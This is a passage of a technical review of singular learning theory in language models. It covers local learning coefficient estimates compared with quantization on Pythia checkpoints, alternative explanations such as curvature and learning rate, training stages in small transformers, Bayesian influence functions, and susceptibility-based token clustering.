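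The theorem assumes the examples are independent and that the model can represent the true distribution exactly. Urdshals and colleagues call the independence assumption a severe weakness for language. They argue that it is less of a problem for pretraining loss, where one can treat each full context window as a single example, but they do not extend the theory to fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

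A real compression scheme doesn't use this ideal code. It rounds each weight to a grid, and the step from the theorem to the grid is a heuristic argument. With grid spacing h, rounding places the weights somewhere in a small cell with volume proportional to h^d, where d is the number of weights. The loss stays within ε of its minimum if the whole cell lies inside the low-loss region. Urdshals and colleagues replace this condition with a weaker one, that the cell should have no more volume than the region. At the limit, h^d is about ε^λ (leaving out the logarithmic factor). The number of grid points per weight is proportional to 1/h, so the number of bits per weight is

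b* ≈ (λ/d) log₂(1/ε)

At a fixed tolerance, the bits needed per weight should therefore grow linearly with the LLC.

Comparing volumes alone can give the wrong answer, because a cell can have a small enough volume and still extend outside the region. For a model with two weights and loss w₁², d = 2 and λ = 1/2, so the formula gives ¼ log₂(1/ε) bits per weight. But rounding can move w₁ by h/2, so the loss stays within ε only if h is at most 2√ε. That takes about ½ log₂(1/ε) bits per weight, twice as many. A code that used no bits on w₂, which has no effect on the loss, would reach the formula's total. Ordinary rounding uses the same number of bits for every weight, so the formula is closer to a lower limit than to a prediction of what rounding will achieve.

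### Rounding the Pythia weights

Urdshals and colleagues used a simple form of quantization, which means storing weights with fewer possible values. For each checkpoint:

1. Choose an even number n_q and a range from −r to r. The allowed values are evenly spaced across the range and include zero. There are n_q − 1 of them, with spacing r/(n_q/2 − 1).
2. Clamp the weights, which means moving any weight outside the range to the nearer end.
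3. Round every weight to the nearest allowed value.
4. Measure the loss, try other values of r, and keep the one with the lowest loss.
5. Repeat for other values of n_q. The critical n_q is the smallest one that raises the loss by no more than 0.5.

For example, n_q = 8 and r = 0.06 allow seven values from −0.06 to 0.06 in steps of 0.02. A weight of 0.033 becomes 0.04, −0.008 becomes 0, and 0.11 becomes 0.06. Reducing r would make the steps finer but clamp more large weights, which is why the search in step 4 helps. A high critical n_q means the model depends on fine distinctions between weights and is hard to compress.

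They chose 0.5 because the loss curves bend sharply around that point. This is a large increase in loss, which means the model gives the correct next token 39% less probability than before, on (geometric) average. Someone compressing a model for actual use would normally want a much smaller increase.

The experiments used models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, at checkpoints between steps 2,000 and 90,000. Urdshals and colleagues left out the last 37% of training because the original training runs appeared unstable. The quantization procedure also failed on the 14-million- and 70-million-parameter models at step 90,000, so those two checkpoints are missing.

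In the remaining data, the critical n_q rises with the LLC estimate. For each model size, a straight line accounts for at least 98% of the variance in the critical n_q over a range of checkpoints (R² ≥ 0.98). The fits exclude some plotted checkpoints, which appear as transparent points, and the study gives no rule for excluding them.

There is still decent evidence that the estimates aren't just noise. The chains on the largest models had only 100 steps each, so they could easily have returned estimates in no particular order. But the LLC estimates rise smoothly with training step for every model above 70 million parameters, and a procedure with no sampler ranks the checkpoints in much the same order.

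### Other ways of damaging a model

The main result depends little on the exact tolerance. Urdshals and colleagues repeated the comparison at three tolerances and got curves of similar shape. They also tried other kinds of compression, with more mixed results:

| Method | Measured at the tolerance | Relation to the LLC estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization, best range | Critical n_q | Rises; R² of at least 0.98 over selected checkpoints |
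| Quantization, range set by the largest weight | Critical n_q | Rises, but straight lines fit less well |
| Factorization | Share of parameters kept | Mostly rises; levels off late in training at 6.9B |
| Noise proportional to each weight | Noise strength | Mostly falls, as expected |
| Noise of equal size on every weight | Noise strength | No simple pattern |
| Pruning attention heads | Nothing | Curves too irregular to compare |

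Factorization replaces a weight matrix with a product of smaller ones. It uses the singular value decomposition, which splits the matrix into simple pieces ordered by size, and discards the smallest pieces. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million entries, and keeping 1,024 pieces takes 8.4 million numbers. Urdshals and colleagues factorized selected layers, avoiding the first, the last and any adjacent pairs. In the small models most parameters are in the embeddings, which they did not factorize, so the share of parameters kept is always close to 1 and cannot vary much.

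The levelling-off at 6.9 billion parameters is unfortunate because an independent check would be most useful at that size. The authors suggest that the tolerance may be the cause, because late in training this model's loss curve bends at an increase of between 1 and 1.5 rather than 0.5.

To test pruning, they deleted randomly chosen attention heads, retrained the model for 1,000 steps at a tenth of the original learning rate, and recorded the lowest training loss. The curves were so uneven that they didn't compute critical values, so the pruning results neither support nor undermine the LLC.

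The noise results are the most informative of the additional tests, because adding noise to the weights is close to what the LLC sampler does. Equal noise on every weight gave the messiest agreement, although one would expect it to give the cleanest, since the localized posterior also penalizes distance equally for every weight. Urdshals and colleagues suspect that changes in the size of the weights during training interfere. If so, the same changes could affect quantization. A model whose weights have doubled in size needs about twice as many quantization levels to keep the same spacing, even if its loss is no more sensitive to a change of a given absolute size.

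### Does the fit confirm the formula?

The volume law holds in the limit as ε goes to zero, and ε = 0.5 is not close to that limit. At 0.5, the factor log₂(1/ε) is 1. At a tolerance of 1 it would be 0, and the formula would give zero bits per weight whatever the model's LLC. The factor also depends on the units of the loss. Converting the tolerance of 0.5 from nats to bits makes it 0.72, which lowers the factor to 0.47. When ε is tiny, a change of units hardly affects the factor.

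The sizes don't match either. Urdshals and colleagues report LLC estimates in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of parameters, and call them unrealistic. An estimate of 500 would give b* ≈ 0.00004 bits per weight on the 14-million-parameter model and 0.00000007 on the 6.9-billion-parameter model. The quantization scheme needs at least three allowed values per weight, or about 1.6 bits. The formula could still hold in proportion if the true LLCs were vastly larger than the estimates and rose and fell with them, but the experiment can't establish that.

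At ε = 0.5, the terms that the formula leaves out therefore probably determine the critical n_q. The volume of the low-loss region is roughly cε^λ, and the heuristic argument drops the constant c. In a regular model, c depends on the curvature. A steep bowl and a shallow one have the same λ, but the steep one has a smaller c and needs a finer grid. The λ term would eventually outweigh this constant as the tolerance shrinks, but it need not do so at a tolerance of 0.5.

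There is also a mismatch between the formula and the figures. The formula concerns bits, meaning the logarithm of n_q, and the study's introduction likewise describes a linear relation with compressibility "measured in bits". But the results section describes the critical n_q itself as rising linearly, and the captions give n_q as the plotted quantity without mentioning a logarithmic scale. If the axis is linear, the fits support a different relation from the one the formula implies.

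In practice R² can barely tell the two apart. The table gives the R² of a straight line fitted to evenly spaced points on three curves that aren't straight, depending on how much the LLC changes over the fitted range:

| True relation | LLC doubles | LLC quadruples |
|---|---|---|
| n_q proportional to √LLC | 0.998 | 0.993 |
| n_q proportional to LLC² | 0.993 | 0.977 |
| n_q linear in log(LLC) | 0.992 | 0.970 |

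The last row also resolves the question about bits, because if n_q were exactly proportional to the LLC and the LLC doubled, a linear fit of bits against the LLC would still have an R² of 0.992. A value of 0.98 shows that the relation is smooth and increasing over the chosen checkpoints, but it is weak evidence for any particular formula, especially when the researchers chose the range after seeing the curve.

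The LLC estimates are far from the small-ε limit too. With nβ = 30, an estimate of 100 means that the sampled models' loss was on average 3.3 higher than the checkpoint's, more than six times the tolerance in the quantization test. For comparison, guessing uniformly among Pythia's roughly 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 10.8. Most of the sampled models must have been badly damaged. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, found something similar on Pythia-1B, where chains with standard settings moved each weight by several times its typical size.

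So the check is less independent than it looks. The LLC estimate measures how much damage a given amount of random disturbance does, and the critical n_q measures how little rounding it takes to do a given amount of damage. Both measure how fragile the model is when its weights move a considerable distance. Agreement between them suggests that the sampler picks up real fragility, but it doesn't show that the LLC estimate is close to a learning coefficient.

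### Curvature and the shared trend

Ordinary curvature could produce much of the agreement without any help from singular learning theory. Suppose that the loss is exactly quadratic near a checkpoint, and let T be the trace of the Hessian, the sum of the curvatures in all directions. Rounding with spacing Δ gives each weight an error with variance of about Δ²/12, so the loss rises by about TΔ²/24. Setting this equal to ε, and using Δ ≈ 2r/n_q, gives

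critical n_q ≈ 2r √( T / 24ε )

If most directions are much flatter than the sampler's threshold of 10, each adds about a twentieth of its curvature to the LLC estimate, for a total of about T/20. Both measurements then rise with T, and the critical n_q is proportional to the square root of the LLC estimate. As the table shows, a straight line fits a square root very well. Such a model could be regular, with a true learning coefficient of d/2 at every checkpoint. Real losses are not quadratic at the distances involved, so this only illustrates how the correlation could arise.

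Training time is a second possible cause. Two quantities that both rise smoothly during training will correlate strongly even if they are unrelated. Urdshals and colleagues also plot the critical n_q against the training step and get curves much like those against the LLC. They say this is expected because the LLC rises with the training step, but it also means the plots give little reason to prefer the LLC over the step count as a predictor.

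In the theory, more training leads to a more complex solution, which is harder to compress. If so, the shared trend is the effect one wants to measure, and controlling for training time would remove some of it. But other things also change during training, including the loss, the size of the weights and the learning rate.

The learning rate is a strong alternative explanation for changes in quantization error. *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping, 2025) measured this error over the training of six families of open models. One of the models, SmolLM3, has 3 billion parameters and trained at a constant learning rate for about 10 trillion tokens. Its quantization error rose early in that phase, then stayed fairly level until the developers began to lower the learning rate, when it rose sharply.

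Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues then trained their own models to check this. They built a 160-million-parameter model to Pythia's specifications and lowered its learning rate after different amounts of training, from 12 billion to 100 billion tokens. The final quantization errors were about the same. When they instead used a cosine schedule, which lowers the learning rate gradually over nearly the whole run, the error grew with the amount of training data. Pythia's developers also used a cosine schedule, so one can't separate the effects of more training and a lower learning rate in the Pythia checkpoints.

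They also tracked the Hessian trace, which stayed level while the learning rate was constant and rose abruptly when the rate fell, much like the quantization error. This is consistent with curvature determining the critical n_q, but it is again only a correlation.

### Comparisons that would separate the explanations

A first step would be to correlate changes instead of levels, for example by checking whether the critical n_q jumps between two neighbouring checkpoints when the LLC does. One can also use partial correlations, which remove what the training step, the loss and the size of the weights already predict and correlate what is left.

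Ji and colleagues made this kind of comparison on Pythia-1B, though not for quantization. They divided the model into 144 components (128 attention heads and 16 MLPs) and used the task of closing nested brackets. At all 154 checkpoints, they measured how much the predictions changed when they deleted a component's output. They compared this with the component's curvature, measured by the trace of its Fisher information matrix.

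Over training, a component's curvature and its deletion effect had a median rank correlation of 0.59, which fell to 0.15 after controlling for loss, weight size and training step. With the same controls, changes in the two measures between neighbouring checkpoints had a correlation of 0.51. But pairing each component's curvature with the median deletion effect of all components, instead of its own, still gave 0.50, so most of the agreement came from a trend shared across the whole model. The same could be true of the compression results, which have only one curve per model and no separate components to compare.

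One of Ji and colleagues' results uses only the final checkpoint, so a trend over training can't explain it. They estimated an LLC for each component with a sampler confined to the region where the model's predictions barely change. The estimates ranked the components in much the same order as deletion did, with a rank correlation of 0.64. When they replaced the artificial bracket strings with brackets in natural text, the correlation dropped to 0.16. So LLC estimates can carry information about a billion-parameter model beyond its stage of training, but this evidence comes from one model and depends heavily on the inputs.

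The compression study also doesn't show that the LLC carries information beyond curvature. Ji and colleagues point out that earlier work at this scale never separated the two. Inside their confined region, the first correction beyond curvature was about 0.03% of the estimate at one representative setting. The compression study could be extended by computing the Hessian trace for the same checkpoints and checking whether the LLC still predicts the critical n_q after controlling for the trace. The LLC should be compared with other measures of complexity in the same way. *Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis* (2026), for example, proposes a measure based on patterns in the binary digits of the weights, also as a guide to how far one can quantize a model.

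An easier test would be to vary the tolerance ε. If curvature and uniform rounding determine the result, cutting ε to a quarter should double the critical n_q, which adds one bit per weight at every checkpoint. If the formula holds instead, the increase should be 2λ/d bits per weight, and therefore larger at checkpoints with a larger LLC. Urdshals and colleagues already have curves for three tolerances, but they compare only the curves' shapes. Smaller tolerances would also bring the experiment closer to the limit in which the theory holds.

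The most convincing test would be an experiment on the training itself. No such experiment seems to exist yet, nor does any independent replication of the original quantization study. The runs that Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues trained would suit it well, because their quantization error hardly changes while the learning rate is constant, even though training continues. If the LLC estimate kept climbing through this phase, it would be tracking training time, but if it stayed level and then rose with the error as the learning rate fell, it would be tracking something closer to compressibility.

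Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues' runs with different peak learning rates can be compared at equal training time, and higher rates gave lower quantization error. If the LLC measures compressibility, it should be lower in the runs with higher rates. There is some reason to expect this, because Lau and colleagues found that the LLC responds to the learning rate in image networks as a complexity measure should. Averaging the weights of several checkpoints would provide another test. For a 160-million-parameter model trained at a constant rate, Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found that averaging gave a lower loss after 3-bit quantization than any of the runs in which they lowered the learning rate. If the LLC measures compressibility, the averaged model should also have a lower LLC than those runs, under the same sampler settings.

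## Do the training stages seen in small transformers appear in larger ones?

The LLC rises as Pythia models train, but we can't tell from a steady rise what the models are learning, or when. In a much smaller transformer, researchers had earlier seen the LLC change in steps with short plateaus between them, and the steps roughly corresponded to different skills.

### Five stages in a model with 3 million parameters

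Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, trained a language model with about 3 million parameters on part of the Pile. It had two layers of attention heads and no MLP layers. They estimated the LLC throughout training, smoothed the curve, and looked for points where its slope against the logarithm of the training step was close to zero. They used these plateaus as the boundaries of five stages, LM1 to LM5:

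| Stage | Last step | Change in loss | Change in LLC | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Bigrams (which token tends to follow the current one) |
| LM2 | 6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Multigrams (common sequences of three or more tokens, sometimes with gaps) |
| LM3 | 8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Previous-token heads |
| LM4 | 17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads |
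| LM5 | 50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | No major change found |

An induction head continues repeated sequences. If the name "Marta Klein" appeared earlier in a text and the model has just read "Marta" again, the head finds the token that followed "Marta" last time and makes "Klein" more likely. It relies on a previous-token head in the layer below, which marks each token with information about the one before it. That explains why previous-token heads would develop first.

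The boundaries come from the LLC curve alone, so Hoogland and colleagues checked them against separate measurements. For example, the model's predictions were closest to bigram statistics near the end of LM1. Other changes matched the boundaries less closely. The previous-token heads kept getting stronger through LM4, and the heads that later formed the induction circuit had already begun working together in LM2. Other training runs gave similar stages. The stages coincide with changes inside the model, but it is unknown whether one causes the other.

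The trade-off between loss and complexity can explain why the LLC rises in steps, but not why the loss and the LLC both fell in LM3. To leading order, a Bayesian learner would have preferred the later solution all along. Hoogland and colleagues saw much bigger falls in a second transformer, with 50,000 parameters, trained on synthetic regression problems. Its LLC rose by about 170 and then fell by 56 over two stages, whereas the fall in LM3 was only about 3% of the rise up to that point and might, on its own, have been noise. They say that fully explaining such falls in theory is an open problem. In the regression model they also tried statistics of the Hessian, which didn't show the clear boundaries that the LLC did. This is some evidence, though from a tiny model, that the LLC can reveal changes that Hessian statistics don't show.

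The formula for estimating the LLC assumes that the checkpoint is a minimum, but early in training the loss is still falling quickly. Gradient steps in the sampling chain therefore act like further training, and the average loss along the chain can drop below the checkpoint's loss, which would make the estimate negative. Hoogland and colleagues got stable estimates throughout training by making the localization strength γ large enough.

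### How individual heads took on different roles

One LLC for a whole network can't show which parts of it are changing. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, therefore restricted the measurement to a chosen set of weights V and a chosen data distribution q′:

λ̂(V, q′) = nβ ( E[L′(w)] − L′(w*) )

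Here L′ is the loss on q′, and the average is taken over a localized posterior in which only the weights in V can vary. In practice, the sampler takes its batches from q′ and discards the part of each step that would change any other weight. If V is one attention head and q′ is the training data, this is the same restricted LLC estimate that underlies the head's susceptibility.

Wang and colleagues computed this refined LLC for every head of the same kind of two-layer model. The heads' LLC curves were similar at first but separated during training. When a standard clustering algorithm grouped the heads by the shapes of their curves, the groups matched the types they had assigned by studying what each head did. In the second layer, heads with a high refined LLC tended to have memorized many multigrams, while heads with a low one tended to follow a simple rule, such as induction or bracket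 matching, as one would hope from a measure of complexity. The match is a bit less impressive for the multigram heads, because that label covered every head that didn't fit another category.

The model's two induction heads had almost the same refined LLC at the end of training, but when Wang and colleagues measured it on computer code instead, one head's value was much higher. They predicted that the head with the higher value had specialized in patterns common in code. When they disabled it, the model's predictions that worsened most did tend to involve punctuation and special characters.

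They also measured each head's refined LLC on text generated by a one-layer transformer, which contained only the simpler patterns such a model can learn. Each head's value was similar to its value on ordinary text until around LM3, when the two began to diverge. They interpreted this as the heads losing some of their information about simple multigrams, perhaps to make room for patterns that need both layers. This may also partly explain why the whole model's LLC fell in LM3, but the experiment doesn't establish this.

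### The LLC over Pythia's training

For models with a billion or more parameters, the closest comparison is the set of LLC curves from the compression study. These curves start at step 2,000 and rise smoothly for every Pythia model from 160 million parameters up. Urdshals and colleagues report no plateaus, falls or stage boundaries.

The curves for the three smallest models, with 14, 31 and 70 million parameters, are less regular. These models are the nearest in size to the one with 3 million, but Urdshals and colleagues don't link the irregularities to stages or to anything the models learned. For the 14-million-parameter model, they suspect that instability in training caused a very large estimate at step 90,000.

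A smooth rise after step 2,000 is weak evidence against stages, because the curves start late. By then a Pythia model has already read about 4 billion tokens. In the small transformer, LM1 and LM2 produced 85% of the net rise in the LLC over the whole run. If larger models are similar, much of the interesting part of the curve may lie before the first checkpoint in the study. (We can't match the steps directly, because different training runs use different batch sizes.)

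Later stages could also be hard to see. A brief dip of 3% might fall between checkpoints or be lost in the noise of a few hundred draws. Larger models also have many more heads, and if these change at different times, their separate steps could add up to a smooth curve. Hoogland and colleagues also expected changes to be more gradual in larger models, though still with brief pauses between them. Urdshals and colleagues didn't run the plateau-finding procedure because they were comparing the LLC with compressibility.

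Refined LLCs would avoid the problem of adding up many heads. Ji and colleagues did something similar on Pythia-1B, but they tracked each component's curvature over training and estimated component LLCs only at the final checkpoint. So their results don't show heads separating into types over training, as the refined LLC curves did in the small model.

### Influence between tokens over training

Influence between pieces of text could also change in stages. Lee and colleagues derived this from their formula for a posterior split between two regions, U and V. One term in the formula is proportional to π_U π_V, the product of the regions' probabilities. In the earlier example with equal probabilities, that term was 0.15. With probabilities of 90% and 10%, it would be 0.09 × 1.0 × 0.6 = 0.054, and it is zero once the posterior is all in one region. Influence may therefore peak while the posterior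 is moving from one solution to another, especially for the examples on which the solutions differ most. It may also change sign, because two examples that help each other under one solution can interfere under the other.

However, a chain held near one checkpoint usually misses the term that produces the peak. A sign change is easier to detect because the influence near the checkpoint only has to differ from one stage to the next.

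Lee and colleagues first tried the idea on a two-layer linear network that learned the features of eight objects. The network learned to separate animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and then finer categories. Early in training, weighting the dog more heavily improved the network's performance on the sparrow, because both are animals. Later, when the network was learning to tell mammals from birds, it made performance on the sparrow worse. Retraining the network without the dog gave a similar pattern. Lee and colleagues had chosen the sampler settings that agreed best with retraining, so this agreement isn't a blind test of the BIF. However, a classical influence function with damping also showed the pattern.

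They used only small language models: the public checkpoints of Pythia-14M, their own retrained copy of that model, and a transformer with 3 million parameters. The largest has 14 million parameters, about 70 times fewer than a billion, although the abstract describes the language-model results as "at scale".

Researchers used the normalised Bayesian influence function (BIF) to measure influence between individual tokens on the public Pythia-14M checkpoints, using 600 sequences of 55 tokens each. They sorted the tokens into classes, such as parts of words, word endings, opening brackets and closing brackets. Another class was induction tokens, which had followed the same preceding token earlier in the sequence. They then averaged the influence between each pair of classes at several checkpoints.

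The losses on induction tokens began to move together as early as step 128. The effect grew for about 30,000 steps, then seemed to peak and decline. Lee and colleagues note that *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges and colleagues, 2024), which studied circuits in Pythia models, found that induction starts and peaks at about the same times. Opening and closing brackets helped each other very early in training but soon began to interfere, presumably because the model had to learn when to use which.

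They trained their own copy of Pythia-14M because the public checkpoints were too far apart between steps 1,000 and 10,000. They saved a checkpoint every 100 steps for the first 20,000 steps, and measured influence on sequences of random tokens in which the second half repeated the first. No two sequences shared any tokens, so they had only the repetition in common. The influence between the repeated halves of different sequences rose sharply as the induction heads formed, while the influence between the other parts hardly changed. This is good evidence that the BIF responds to induction itself. However, the heads' induction scores, which measure how strongly they attend to the right earlier token, began to rise slightly before the BIF did, so the BIF doesn't give early warning of induction.

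### Can an example have influence before the model has seen it?

An obvious objection to measuring influence at step 128 is that a Pythia model has completed less than 0.1% of its training by then, so it has never seen most of the examples whose influence one might want to measure.

Lee and colleagues reply that the BIF is a derivative with respect to an example's weight in the total loss. The derivative is taken at a weight of 1 if the model has already been trained on the example, and at a weight of 0 if it hasn't, which shows how the model would respond to adding the example. The procedure is the same in both cases because the batches used to run the chain are separate from the texts whose losses it records.

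This answers the mathematical objection, since the covariance formula holds at any weight, but it also changes what the BIF means. At an early checkpoint, the BIF is mostly a forecast of the effect an example would have if the model trained on it now, rather than a record of the effect it has already had. The artificial sequences were never in the training data, so their BIF can't be such a record.

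A forecast can be tested by changing the training, and Lee and colleagues did this with the 3-million-parameter transformer. In separate runs, they multiplied the loss on induction tokens by four during one window of 500 steps. They kept the initial weights and the order of the data the same in every run:

| Window with extra weight | Effect on induction heads |
|---|---|
| Steps 0–500 and other early windows | Delayed or prevented |
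| Steps 2,000–2,500 | Formed much as without the intervention |
| Steps 4,000–4,500 and 5,000–5,500 | Formed sooner |

During the early windows the BIF between induction tokens was higher, which indicates interference, while during the later ones it was dropping quickly. Without any intervention the induction heads formed at around step 7,000, but with extra weight in a late window they formed as early as step 5,000. The same data could help or hinder depending on when it was given extra weight, and the BIF correctly indicated which.

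It's less clear that this requires the BIF. One could predict much the same result from the simpler rule that extra practice helps most when a skill is about to develop anyway. The experiment also used only one starting point and data order, so it doesn't show how much the timing would shift with another random seed.

### Behaviour in models of up to 12 billion parameters

No sampling is needed to study whether large models learn in a similar order. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) followed the predictions of all the Pythia sizes from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. At each checkpoint they recorded the probability the model gave to each of about 78,000 words in ordinary sentences that weren't in its training data. They compared these with n-gram probabilities for n from 1 to 5, which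 depend only on how often a word follows the previous n − 1 words in the Pile. For n = 1, this is just the word's frequency.

In every model, the match between predictions and n-gram probabilities peaked first for single words, then for bigrams, then for longer sequences. As the match with longer sequences improved, the match with shorter ones declined, especially in larger models. Together, word frequency, n-gram probability and the similarity in meaning between a word and its context accounted for up to 98% of the variation in the models' predictions.

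This is the best evidence here that part of the small model's development carries over to larger models. The order is the same as in LM1 and LM2, where the small transformer learned bigrams and then longer sequences, and the study includes five models with a billion parameters or more. Differences between random seeds were very small, although the extra Pythia seeds only cover models up to 410 million parameters. The study can't confirm that there are boundaries between the stages, because the peaks are part of gradual curves that overlap.

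The match with n-gram statistics also doesn't show what is happening inside the models. A model can match them without storing n-grams, because common sequences are common in new text too, and any good predictor will reflect that. Michaelov and colleagues also trained Mamba and RWKV models, which aren't transformers, on the same data as a Pythia-style transformer of similar size. From step 80 on, the predictions of all these models had correlations of at least 0.93 with one another. Since Mamba and RWKV make such similar predictions without a transformer's attention heads, one can't infer from these phases which heads have formed.

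This method mostly can't detect the later stages, because an induction head uses repetition within the current text, whereas n-gram counts come from the whole training set. The test sentences also contain little repetition for induction to use. Each is a single sentence with no capitalized words after the first word, which excludes most names like "Marta Klein".

The n-gram results could still help to test the LLC at scale, because they show when a large model's behaviour changes. The LLC curves begin at step 2,000, but Pythia has 12 earlier public checkpoints. Estimating the LLC at all 12 for the 6.9-billion-parameter model would take about 42 hours on one H200, at three and a half hours each, if the sampler settings still work that early in training. If the small model's first stages carry over to larger models, the LLC should level off around when the match with bigrams peaks.

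## Do susceptibilities find the same structure in larger models?

A model's predictions alone can't show which of its parts produce them. Susceptibilities may help, because a token's susceptibility vector has one entry for each component, and tokens that the model handles similarly should have similar vectors. Baker and colleagues call the search for patterns in these vectors structural inference. They first tried it on the two-layer transformer with 3 million parameters, in which earlier work had identified the induction heads.

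### Induction in the small model

Baker and colleagues took 20,000 tokens from each dataset and made a table for each layer, with a row for every token and a column for each of the layer's eight heads. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the rows vary most.

The first component accounted for 95% of the variance in the first layer and 99% in the second. It gave every head about the same weight. Nearly all the heads tended to express spaces and the starts of words, and to suppress word endings, repeated sequences and closing brackets.

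The second component accounted for 1.8% of the variance in the first layer and 0.4% in the second, but it separated the heads of the induction circuit from the others. The signs indicated that the circuit's heads expressed induction tokens while the other heads suppressed them. Three more models trained from different random seeds gave the same result. There are 127 ways to split eight heads into two groups, so this is very unlikely to be chance, despite the component's small size.

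The third component was partly about closing brackets. Earlier experiments had linked three of its five heads with positive weights to matching brackets, a suggestive but less clear result. The susceptibilities also correlated very little with the tokens' losses or with the effect of deleting a head, so they aren't just a complicated way to measure either.

In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang and colleagues followed the same vectors through training and mapped them with UMAP, an algorithm that flattens high-dimensional data while trying to keep neighbouring points close together. At step 900, different kinds of token were mixed on the map. By step 17,500, after the induction heads had formed, induction tokens lay along one side and word endings along the other.

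UMAP can distort the distances between groups, but a direct measurement agrees with the maps. Between steps 9,000 and 17,500, the second component's share of the variance among induction tokens rose from 2.3% to 6.4%. The maps for the other three seeds had much the same layout, although different heads had become induction heads.

The maps also showed a new structure, which Wang and colleagues named the "spacing fin". It consists of spaces and newlines that follow other spaces and newlines. The number of preceding ones grows towards the edge of the fin, up to several hundred. The researchers suggest that the model has learned to count spaces, but they don't know how.

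The fin shows why it can be hard to look for the same structure in another model. The small model's vocabulary has 5,000 tokens, and long gaps are often made of many separate space tokens. Pythia's vocabulary has single tokens for runs of up to 24 spaces, so a Pythia model has much less counting to do.

### Modes of the data distribution

Gordon and colleagues wanted a theory of why tokens form groups. They start from a table of the true probabilities q(y|x) of each next token y after each context x, with a column for every context and a row for every token. The singular value decomposition splits this table into modes, each of which pairs a pattern over contexts with a pattern over next tokens.

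A token in its context has a propensity for each pair of patterns:

s_αβ(xy) = (how strongly x fits context pattern α) × (how strongly y fits token pattern β)

Its susceptibility vector is then

χ_xy = Σ s_αβ(xy) χ_αβ − χ̄

where χ_αβ is the vector of the components' responses to that pair of patterns, and χ̄ makes the average over all tokens zero. The propensities depend only on the data, and the responses χ_αβ don't depend on the particular token. If two tokens follow their contexts for similar reasons, they have similar propensities and therefore similar susceptibility vectors.

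Gordon and colleagues illustrate this with three equally common contexts, all ending in a full stop. A capitalized word always follows the first context and a newline always follows the second. Either can follow the third. If the two are equally likely there, the first mode is the average of the two continuations and the second is the contrast between them. The propensities work out as follows:

| Context | Next token | s₁₁ | s₁₂ | s₂₁ | s₂₂ |
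|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always a capital | Capital | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Always a newline | Newline | 0.71 | −0.71 | −0.87 | 0.87 |
| Either | Capital | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Either | Newline | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 | 0 |

A model that has not learned the contrast doesn't respond to any pair involving the second mode, so only the s₁₁ column matters and all four rows get the same susceptibility vector. Once the model learns the contrast, these vectors can differ. Tokens can therefore have similar vectors either because they are similar or because the model doesn't distinguish them.

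The proposed explanation for clusters is that their members share one dominant mode, such as s₂₂. This works for two tokens that only appear together, but less well in the table, where the terms that mix modes are about as large as the others and are the only ones that distinguish a definite capital from a definite newline. So the theory gives a good reason to expect similar tokens to be close together, but not to expect one cluster per mode.

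The equation is also true of any network, trained or untrained, because it is just a change of coordinates. The claim that could be false is that a model's response to a mode starts near zero and grows as the model learns the pattern. Nobody can check this directly on real text, because the true probabilities q(y|x) are unknown.

### From 780,000 tokens to 510 clusters

Gordon and colleagues did most of their work on Pythia-14M. They took 780,000 tokens in equal numbers from 13 subsets of the Pile, regardless of each subset's size. One subset consists of automatically generated mathematics problems.

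To find groups, they built a graph with a node for each token and edges between tokens with similar vectors. A good cluster has many edges inside it and few leading out, and conductance measures this:

conductance of S = (total weight of edges leaving S) / (total weight of all edge ends in S)

An edge inside S has two ends in S, so it counts twice in the denominator. (If S holds more than half of all the edge ends in the graph, the denominator uses the rest of the graph instead.)

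For example, take eight tokens, where A, B, C and D are full stops and E, F, G and H are commas. Suppose that every full stop has an edge to every other full stop, every comma has an edge to every other comma, and D has an edge to E. All edges have weight 1. The full stops have six edges among themselves and one leading out, so their conductance is 1/(2·6 + 1) ≈ 0.08. The mixed group A, B, E and F has two edges inside and nine leading out, so its conductance is 9/(2·2 + 9) ≈ 0.69.

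The full procedure was:

1. Rescale each component's susceptibilities to have mean 0 and variance 1. Then subtract each token's average over the components, which removes the tendency of all components to respond in the same way.
2. Connect each token to its 45 nearest neighbours, with closer neighbours getting heavier edges. The weights adjust for how crowded each region is.
3. Pick a random token as a seed, and rank other tokens by personalized PageRank. This measures how often a random walk along the edges would visit each token if it kept jumping back to the seed, here with a probability of 0.001 at each step.
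4. Go down the ranking and cut it off where the tokens so far have the lowest conductance.
5. Discard the seed if the group has fewer than 20 tokens. If the group takes in over 99% of the ranked tokens, treat all the ranked tokens as part of the undifferentiated main body and set them aside. Otherwise, record a cluster.
6. Repeat with new seeds until fewer than 0.1% of the tokens remain.

This gave 510 clusters averaging 976 tokens each. If they don't overlap, they contain about 64% of the sample. The listed steps reject groups because of their size but set no upper limit on conductance, so the number of clusters alone doesn't show how well separated they are.

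Some clusters separate different uses of the same token. An asterisk that means multiplication is in a different cluster from one that marks italics, and an opening bracket in f(x) is in a different cluster from one in the multiple-choice label (a). Other clusters group different tokens, such as "will", "must" and "should" after a subject, or "However", "Thus" and "Therefore" at the start of a sentence.

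Some clusters also form sets that cover successive parts of a longer structure. In HTML, for example, separate clusters contain the opening angle bracket, the tag's name, its attributes and the start of the closing tag. Gordon and colleagues suggest that such links between clusters reflect interacting structure in the model. But the order of these parts comes from the rules of HTML, so the clusters only show that the model responds differently to each part.

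The language model Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the cluster labels, and the researchers reviewed them. The researchers also checked 30 random tokens from each of twelve clusters. In seven of the twelve, over 90% of the tokens fitted the theme, and only one cluster fell below 75%. There are probably fewer than 510 distinct patterns, because some clusters overlap. For example, two clusters both consist of "the" after "that", and at least three consist mainly of "and" in lists and after commas.

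### Comparisons with other methods

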